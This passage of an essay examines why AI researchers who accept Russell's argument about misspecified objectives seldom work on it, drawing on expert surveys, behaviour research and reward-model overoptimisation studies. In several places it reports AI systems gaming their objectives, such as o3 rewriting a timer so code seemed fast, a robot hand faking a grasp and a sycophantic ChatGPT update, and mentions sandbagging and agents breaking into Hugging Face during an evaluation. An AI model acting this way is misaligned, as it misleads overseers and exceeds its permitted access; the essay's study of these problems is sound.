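In this example, 18 people, or 1.8 per cent of the field, end up working on the concern, although 80 per cent of those who understand the argument agree with it. A survey that explains the argument before asking for an opinion, as AI Impacts does with Russell's argument, takes respondents through the first two steps and might well find 80 per cent agreement across the whole field. Everyone in the example is sincere, and no step stops more than three quarters of the people who reach it.

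The final number of workers is the product of all the pass rates, so adding ten percentage points has the largest effect on the lowest rate. Raising agreement from 80 to 90 per cent adds about two workers, while raising the share who rank the concern first from 25 to 35 per cent adds about seven. Persuading everyone who understands the argument but disagrees would bring the total only to between 22 and 23.

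Cost can change which step is best to fund. If raising the ranking step by ten points costs three times as much as raising the next step by ten, the same money adds about 2.4 workers at the ranking step and 3.6 at the next one. A list of good starter problems might then be a better investment than a debate about priorities.

This calculation assumes that people who pass one step because of a remedy are as likely to pass the later steps as those who passed it without help. That is probably too optimistic, because someone who needed a lot of persuading to rank the concern first may give up sooner when she can't find a supervisor. The steps also affect one another. A researcher who sees no way to contribute may therefore rank the concern lower, so a promising method could raise the pass rate at both steps.

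### What AI experts know about the concern

The best evidence on how AI experts fare at the first three steps comes from a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded (about 10 per cent). Respondents rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts. They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, read a short text, and rated the statements again.

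In the paper's results, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the abstract gives 78. Familiarity with the concepts was much lower.

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
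| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Instrumental convergence, which Russell described in 2014, is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

The abstract also differs from the results in a way that matters more than one percentage point. It says only 21 per cent of experts had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The table combines experts who had never heard of the concept with those who had only heard of it, and together they make up 63 per cent. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so the share who had heard of it is higher than 37 per cent by an unknown amount. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude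 that most experts stop at the first step because they have never heard of the concept, when many may have heard the term without learning what it means.

People who don't know the term may still know the idea. About half of the respondents (51 per cent) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so at least 14 per cent accepted much of the idea though they had at most heard of the term. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of their own field. Some 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling how variables depend on one another.

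Many respondents agreed without having passed the previous step. 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 40 per cent must have been in both groups. Similarly, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with that and also thought researchers should be concerned. The two opinions are compatible, but someone who holds both has little reason to change her research.

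#### Two clusters of belief

Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off systems that misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected such systems to try to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to be concerned. The first cluster knew less about AI safety concepts, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

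The evidence for that suggestion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry a lot, could have produced part of the correlation. There were probably only seven of them, because their average scores are all multiples of one seventh. The correlation between answers also does not show that there are two separate camps, because a single scale running from relaxed to worried would produce much the same pattern.

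#### The reading test

A randomised test can avoid the question of which came first. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: Russell's 2014 comment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* containing a vivid near-future scenario, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI.

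Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but its effect on their beliefs did not clearly differ from that of the other texts. Field sees this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and find it hard to change their minds.

The sample may also have been too small to show an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. Answers typically varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so the averages of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest effect. The test does make it unlikely that a few minutes with a good argument will transform what most experts believe. Nobody followed up with the participants,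 so the test can't show whether they would change their work.

### From intention to action

Someone who has passed the first six steps may still not act. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, and *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people carry out about half of their intentions. Most of the gap comes from "inclined abstainers", who mean to act and don't. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) cites a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 per cent of those who intended to act did not, while only 7 per cent of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway.

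Another way to measure the gap is to correlate the strength of people's intentions with what they later do. The average correlation across 422 studies was 0.53, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found 0.41 for exercise. Experiments are more relevant for anyone who hopes to change behaviour by changing minds. According to Sheeran and Webb, experiments that produced a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation.

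Calling Russell's problem important is further from action than stating an intention to work on it. Researchers sometimes confuse intention with action in their own studies. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people because its title claimed that certain interventions "motivate action" on climate change, although the study had measured only what participants intended to do.

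People are more likely to act on an intention that stays stable over time, and on one that comes from their own view of the outcome rather than from social pressure. Making a plan in the form "if this happens, then I will do that" also helps. Across 94 studies, such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. For example, a researcher might decide that if her paper is accepted in May, she will spend June reproducing a published case of reward hacking. Most of the evidence concerns smaller acts, such as taking medicine, so it's uncertain how much such a plan would help a researcher change direction.

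Announcing an intention can make people less likely to act on it. When the intention is part of how they want to see themselves and others notice it, they may feel that they are already that kind of person. A researcher who is praised for signing an open letter on AI safety could therefore be less likely to start a project. But monitoring progress works better when it is public, so it may be wiser to publicise what people have done than what they plan to do.

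#### Researchers who promised to share their data

A closer test is whether researchers keep their own promises. Many journals require authors to state whether others can have their data. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) looked at articles published in 333 open-access journals in January 2019 and found 1,792 whose authors had offered to share data on request. When asked, only 122 authors, or 6.8 per cent, sent it.

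Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, a doctoral thesis on the same study, puts the number at 123 and reports that more than four fifths of the authors never replied, even after a reminder. About a quarter of the 132 reasons Gabelica lists for not sharing were that ethical rules or patients' consent forms ruled it out, that the author no longer had access to the data, or that the data belonged to someone else. Other authors stopped replying after asking for details of the study, or after receiving the signed confidentiality agreement they had asked for. One asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?"

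The promises also did little to predict who would share data. In an earlier study of 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology, Gabelica found 24 reports with a statement about data sharing. Researchers sent data for one of these and for 23 of the 595 without a statement. Both rates are about 4 per cent, although with only 24 promises, one more reply with data would have doubled the first.

These authors had unusually little reason to keep their word. They wrote the statement because the journal wanted one, and the request came two years later from a stranger who could offer them nothing in return. Some may never have seen the email. Authors may be more likely to keep promises that fall due at publication, when anyone can check them. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describes a study of 7,750 biomedical papers in which 9 per cent contained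 a pledge to make all the data public and 3 per cent fulfilled it, so even then only one promise in three was kept.

### Shallow, blocked or hidden

If most of a field agrees with a concern but few people act on it, their belief may be shallow, something may be preventing them from acting, or they may be hiding their agreement from one another.

#### The belief is shallow

A researcher may accept an argument when she hears it and then hardly think of it again. Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity gives some support to this explanation, although Field uses it to explain scepticism rather than inaction. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues supports it better, because so few researchers named alignment and control without a prompt. If belief is this shallow, we would expect the same people to give different answers a few months later or when they first read an objection, and to stick to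 their old topics even when they are free to choose new ones.

#### The belief is real, but obstacles block it

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. Such studies are rare in the field, even though its purpose is to protect people. The researchers broadly agreed that these studies are valuable, but a lack of time, funding and participants was the main obstacle. Many also reported tensions with their mentors or institutions.

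But obstacles weren't the whole explanation, since technical researchers valued human studies less than the others did. Many of the 93 had also attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they had already made a move into this area that most AI researchers haven't. For the wider field, the equivalent obstacles include the difficulty of switching topics. If these are the main problem, removing them should get people working on safety without further persuasion.

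Asking people what is stopping them isn't enough. *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline* surveyed general practitioners, who most often blamed their patients' behaviour (65.6 per cent) and least often their own disagreement with a recommendation (6.6 per cent). Yet their self-reported adherence was most strongly related to their knowledge, their attitudes and features of the guideline itself. People may find it easier to name an outside obstacle than to admit that they are unconvinced.

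#### People hide the belief because they misjudge their peers

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one opinion but think most of the others hold a different one. For example, each of ten researchers in a laboratory may worry about misspecified objectives and assume the other nine consider the subject science fiction. If so, none of them will bring it up, and each will take the silence as proof that the others aren't worried.

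In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran describes a related behaviour called preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. A doctoral student may keep quiet about AI safety because she knows exactly what her supervisor thinks of it. Accurate information can end pluralistic ignorance, which depends on a mistake about what other people think, but preference falsification doesn't require such a mistake.

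If concern about AI becomes respectable, researchers may also falsify their views by claiming more concern in public than they feel, and the gap between what they say and what they work on will grow.

An investigator can detect either kind of hiding by asking a random half of the researchers to answer anonymously and the other half to answer under their names, and asking everyone to guess what share of their colleagues are concerned. If 70 per cent express concern anonymously, 40 per cent do so under their names, and the average guess is 30 per cent, then people are hiding their concern and underestimating how many others share it. If all three figures are close to 70 per cent, hiding can't explain why so few researchers work on the problem.

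#### Telling the explanations apart

Three further tests separate the explanations more directly, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Test | Belief is shallow | Belief is blocked | Belief is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people anonymously again after six months | Many answers change | Answers stay much the same | Answers stay much the same |
| Give a random group time and money for any topic they like | They continue their old work | Many start safety work | They continue their old work if colleagues would notice a change |
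| Tell a random group how many colleagues share the concern | Little changes | Little changes | More people speak up, and some start safety work |

The last test needs some care, because people may treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence. A researcher who learns that 70 per cent of her field is worried may conclude that there is something to worry about. If she also expresses more concern in her anonymous answers, the information has persuaded her. If those answers stay the same while she starts to speak up or changes her work, she was probably hiding her view before. Threshold models address how many colleagues she needs to see act before she joins in.

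Different explanations may apply to different researchers in the same field, and more than one can apply to the same person. A student whose supervisor dislikes safety work has a reason to hide her concern and lacks the freedom to act on it. If she gets her own funding but still has to work alongside him, she may continue her old project, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that she was never very concerned.

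Something roughly like the last test has already happened in AI. In May 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which made it harder to believe that no serious colleague was worried. Safety's share of conference papers then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while support for more safety research hardly changed. This could have happened because some researchers had been hiding their concern, or because obstacles to the work had been reduced, for instance as capable language models became easy to obtain and study. Nobody randomised who saw the statement, so the timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

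## Deciding whether the concern deserves priority now

A researcher who calls a problem important may still be right to work on something else. Solving the problem could do a great deal of good, but if nobody yet knows how to make progress on it, a year spent on it would probably be wasted.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, counted this as part of what makes a problem important. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he described joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. About a week later, he asked which important problems they were working on. He then asked why they spent their time on anything else, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

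Hamming considered a problem important to a researcher only if she had "a reasonable attack" on it, however great its consequences. He didn't count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important problems, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, because nobody had a way to attack them. His story is therefore not a rebuke to someone who endorses Russell's argument but studies something else because she has no reasonable attack on the problem. The LessWrong commenter who defended the survey respondents was relying on Hamming's definition.

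Under Hamming's criterion, a researcher who has no attack on a problem still has to look for one. Hamming admired scientists who couldn't solve a problem, studied why, and got an important result that way. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, didn't know how to construct a good code, so he asked how well a random code would do on average. He proved that the average was arbitrarily good, which meant that at least one good code exists. Hamming also warned that famous scientists often attempt only big problems and neglect the small ones that grow into big ones. In AI safety, a researcher may have a good idea about why one particular robot exploits its reward, even if they don't know how to align a superhuman system.

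### What one more researcher adds

Most researchers can see a way into several problems, and Hamming's criterion doesn't help them choose among these. Effective altruists, who try to work out where time and money do the most good, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours gives career advice on this basis. In one simple version, the value of one more researcher is the product of

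- the good that a complete solution would do (importance),
- the share of the problem that a doubling of the workforce would solve (tractability), and
- one divided by the number of people already working on it (neglectedness).

Here is an example with invented numbers. It assumes that everyone who joins during a doubling contributes equally.

| Problem | Value of a complete solution | Share solved by doubling the workforce | Current workers | Value of one more worker |
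|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives for superhuman systems | 1,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.1 |
| Reward hacking in coding assistants | 300 | 20% | 100 | 0.6 |
| Labelling errors in image data | 20 | 50% | 20 | 0.5 |

A researcher can tell a survey team, without contradicting herself, that the most important problem would be her worst next project. She might think that correcting image labels matters one fiftieth as much, but that she would do five times as much good by working on it, and slightly more good than that by studying reward hacking.

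Her own skills can change the answer. If she is an expert on image data and would be half as productive on reward hacking, she would add 0.3 there and 0.5 if she stays on labelling errors. The answer also depends on how many other people move. Once 20 more have moved to reward hacking, the next person would add only 0.5 there, the same as on labelling errors, and would no longer have a reason to prefer the safety problem.

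The tractability column is the weak point. If doubling the workforce on superhuman systems solved 12 per cent of the problem instead of 2 per cent, one more worker there would be worth as much as one more on reward hacking. Nobody can measure that share in advance, and two sensible people could differ by a factor of six. Much of the disagreement about priorities may come from different estimates of this share, even when people argue as if they disagreed about how bad the danger is.

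### What 53 experts thought was worth funding

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security separately for importance and tractability. Fifty-three responded, each rating only areas they knew. They rated importance by how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that solving an area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

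A more important area can rank below a less important one if it is less tractable. Access control and interface hardening, which limit who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while evaluation methodology scored 4.14 and 4.20. Multiplying the two scores gives access control a promise score of 13.1 and evaluation methodology 17.4.

Two of the rated areas directly concern misspecified objectives. Eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. Iterated distillation and amplification uses supervision of easier tasks to build up supervision of harder ones. Respondents rated both as important (4.25 and 4.00) but were less sure that $10 million would make much progress (3.25 and 3.22 for tractability). They rated monitoring AI agents higher on both importance (4.67) and tractability (4.22).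 On these figures, someone moved by Russell's argument might do more good over two years by watching for bad behaviour than by trying to perfect the objective.

The ranking is fragile, though. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, received a perfect 5.00 for importance from three people. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

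The scale also compresses differences in importance. Respondents can "strongly agree" that an area would significantly reduce severe harm whether it would prevent a hundred deaths or a billion. Importance varied fiftyfold in the invented table but can vary at most fivefold on a five-point scale, so this survey could hardly have identified a problem so important that it deserved priority despite being nearly intractable. The score leaves out neglectedness too, and another researcher may do more good in a less promising area with three people than in a promising one with a thousand.

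All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which in Hamming's terms means they had a reasonable attack on it. The sample probably favored this result, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, and researchers who saw no way forward would presumably have left.

### "Present harms need the effort more"

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and many of them think speculation about future systems draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms are already occurring and result from the actions of the people and companies that deploy AI systems. On this view, worrying about what a future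 machine might want also helps those companies avoid responsibility.

One reply is that the harms that experts consider most severe do not divide neatly into present and future ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information, already a familiar problem. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

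These probabilities deserve some suspicion. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, that would imply about an 89 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. They aren't independent, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but the total still suggests that people who consider risks one at a time overestimate each one. The experts also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only 26.8 per cent of them put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns.

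The Delphi study also doesn't address tractability, and the ethics researchers have a good point about that. Someone who studies a biased hiring tool can find the applicants it wrongly rejected and check whether a change helps them, but no one can do the same for an accident that hasn't happened.

But the argument applies to a researcher only if she would otherwise work on present harms. If she leaves image generation for reward hacking, she takes nothing away from work on biased hiring. The argument applies more strongly to a funder with a fixed budget for "responsible AI", because a grant for one kind of work may well leave less money for the other.

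### "Ordinary safeguards will do"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

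Their argument applies directly to misspecified objectives. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a system has to prove reliable where less is at stake before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and that a system that takes its orders too literally will fail that test. The boat that circled in the lagoon, for example, failed in a video game rather than in a real harbour.

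In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of many replies to the essay, oliviahelens grants that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the real question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may be so, but a technology could transform human life without its objectives going wrong, so this reply gives little reason to work on alignment.

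A better reply is that the paperclip argument depends on a system behaving in the test as it will behave later. One of the areas in the 53-expert survey is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also have an incentive to understate what its model can do. Tests can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people discovered the break-in and contained it, as they do with accidents in other industries.

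Another reply is that, by their own account, they forecast the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on the others. Someone can agree with them about the median and still think there is a one in ten chance that control fails badly, which could justify a lot of research for the same reason that people insure their houses.

Someone who accepts the essay in full can still pursue safety research, because its argument is against giving priority to research that assumes people will lose control. If organisations are going to control AI by ordinary means, somebody has to develop the monitoring and evaluations, and the 53 experts considered much the same areas the most tractable.

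### "Safety work speeds up capabilities"

Some people who take the danger very seriously avoid certain kinds of safety research because they fear it will make things worse. The best-known example comes from work on misspecified objectives, in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train systems on human preferences, partly because many goals are too hard to write as a formula. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which attracted money and attention for building more capable models.

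One respondent had the same worry about the area that the 53 experts ranked highest. The respondent feared that learning to forecast new abilities would also help developers produce them, which could offset the safety benefit. The respondent wanted the support to go to independent researchers and academic laboratories, and didn't suggest abandoning the area.

That seems the right kind of answer, because the side effect varies in size between projects. The researcher can subtract it in the calculation above. If her work on reward hacking is worth 0.6 but speeds up capabilities enough to do 0.2 of harm, the net value is 0.4, and she would do better to correct image labels. A method for detecting when an agent tampers with its own logs probably speeds up capabilities much less than a more efficient way to train the agent does.

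Researchers sometimes reply that companies would do the commercially useful work anyway, so one more person hardly speeds it up. By the same reasoning, that person hardly adds to safety either.

### "It is too early"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the danger is a long way off and that nobody can do useful work on it until they know what the dangerous systems will look like, by which time researchers will also have better tools. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

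#### How far off

Researchers' forecasts are one way to check the claim about how far off advanced AI is. In each survey, AI Impacts asked when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question assumed that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Years away at the time |
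|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast wait shrank by 27 years over an eight-year period. The passage of time accounts for eight of those years, and changes in the forecasts account for the other 19. Nearly all of that 19-year revision came after 2022. AI Impacts recruited more widely from 2023, which could have contributed to that year's jump but not to the further five-year shift in 2024.

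The 2042 date depends heavily on the question asked. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the date in December 2024 was 2098, according to Portfolio. This 56-year gap is almost three times the whole revision since 2016, and AI Impacts says the reason for its size isn't clear. The occupation date has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of when machines will reach this level.

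The newer forecasts weaken the argument that the danger is too distant to work on now. Somebody who put off safety work in 2016 because the danger was 45 years away needs another reason today. A precaution also needs to be ready before the chance of needing it reaches 50 per cent. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A person who wants to be 90 per cent sure of having a solution in time would have to work towards 2027.

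Deciding when to start requires an estimate of how long the work will take, as well as the forecasts of when the machines will arrive. If they arrive in 2042 and making objectives safe takes ten years, a start in 2032 is soon enough, but if it takes 25 years, the field is already late. Nobody has a good estimate of how long it will take, and the surveys don't include a question about it.

#### Whether useful work is possible yet

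Ng's other claim, that nobody can do useful work yet, was easier to defend when reward hacking happened mostly in games and simulations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That June METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, rewrote the timer so that the program always seemed fast. Researchers can now study misspecified objectives in systems that people use every day, and test proposed remedies on those systems.

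A sceptic can accept these cases and still think it is too early to work on the larger danger, because the systems that eventually threaten people may be built differently. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 survey in which 52.4 per cent of 103 researchers thought human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and nearly half of the same researchers thought such AI already existed or would arrive within two years. But if a breakthrough does change how AI works, a remedy for today's reward hacking might be of little use.

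Waiting for the breakthrough is also risky. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, warns that the answers will come only when it is too late, and puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Wiener had the same worry about machines that act faster than people can correct them. The prospect of late answers is a reason to start before the evidence is complete, but it also makes a reasonable attack harder to find. If researchers can't test a remedy on the systems that matter most until those systems exist, they have to develop it on weaker ones and hope that it carries over.

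## Turning the concern into a problem researchers can work on

Russell's 2014 comment explains why a capable system with the wrong objective could do great harm, but it doesn't give researchers who accept its argument an experiment to run or a result that would count as progress. Over the following decade, researchers turned parts of the concern into questions they could answer in a few months with a computer, though each measurable version left out other parts of it.

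### What makes a worry researchable

In machine learning, people can usually start work on a problem once they have a precise statement of it, a system to test, a measure of success and a first result to beat. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave them all four for object recognition. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and anyone could test a program on the same photographs. The measure was the error rate, which was how often the right category was missing from the program's five guesses. The best programs of 2011 had an error rate of about 26 per cent. In 2012 a neural network reduced it to about 15 per cent, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

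Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles. A puzzle in his sense has an assured solution and rules about what counts as a solution, but it needn't be important. He noted that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. A scientific community can also become cut off from socially important problems that it can't state in its own terms. If Kuhn was right, a field could sincerely agree that misspecified objectives matter and still neglect them until somebody turned them into puzzles.

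A shared number also lets researchers compare unrelated methods and notice small improvements, which add up over the years. If a computer can calculate it, nobody has to wait for human judges or pay them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, quote the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) "shape a field", for better or worse, and argue that popular benchmarks affect where effort and funding go.

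The drawback is the one Russell described. A community that works hard to raise a number tends to neglect whatever that number doesn't measure, just as the warehouse robot sacrificed care for speed.

### From "Concrete Problems" to chatbots

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, it turned philosophers' worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda of five problems:

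- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking;
- scalable oversight;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- distributional shift, or conditions that differ from those in training.

Amodei and his colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn the reward by closing its eyes. To study this problem, known as reward hacking, they proposed simulated worlds in which a program can distort its own view of its surroundings. An experimenter who builds such a world knows both the reward the program collects and whether it has done the task, so she can measure the difference.

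They deliberately left out extreme scenarios because they thought accidents could be discussed usefully without them, and that including them would probably make the discussion less precise. The simulated worlds also left out the hardest part of Russell's problem. Their designers can write down exactly what they want, but nobody can do that for human values.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems to pursue goals that people recognise but can't write down. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the robot then trains to get a high score from it. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make. Researchers could now measure how much human feedback a system needed to learn a task.

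The scores people gave did not measure whether they had judged correctly. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and people who couldn't tell the difference gave it a good score.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The measure was now the share of comparisons a model won, which any company could calculate for any chatbot.

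A win rate measures what the judges like, and they may like an answer that is wrong or harms somebody else. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT would often follow harmful instructions. The objective had also changed. Russell had asked what happens when a powerful system pursues a goal that omits something people care about, whereas a win rate measures whether people are satisfied with ordinary answers.

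### How a learned objective fails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton came closer to Russell's question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They asked how far a language model can be optimised for a reward model's score before its answers get worse by the standard the reward model is meant to represent. They called this decline overoptimisation.

Testing this with human judges would have required a very large number of judgments, so the researchers replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked them with the large one.

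They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes through training to produce answers with higher scores. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They defined the distance *d* as its square root. For best-of-*n*, the true score *R* followed

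*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here log is the natural logarithm, α is the rate at which the true score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the flaws in the reward model cancel the gain. The following example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3, and a learned score that rises in a straight line, as 1.2*d*. In the experiments, the line was only roughly straight.

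| Answers to choose from | Distance | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, which is 1.67 here, or about 43 answers. Someone who watched only the learned score would see it rise steadily up to 60,000 answers, but by then the true score has lost four fifths of its peak gain.

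Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in the true score. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then picking answers with high learned scores also tends to pick answers with high noise. The true score therefore rises by only Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each point of learned score. If the noise has a fifth of the true score's variance, that is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The true score rises more slowly than the learned score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

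For reinforcement learning the formula was

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score is 1 when the distance *d* is 1. It peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7, returns to zero at about 7.4, and falls to −1.5 at 10.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments standing in for the truth, this formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

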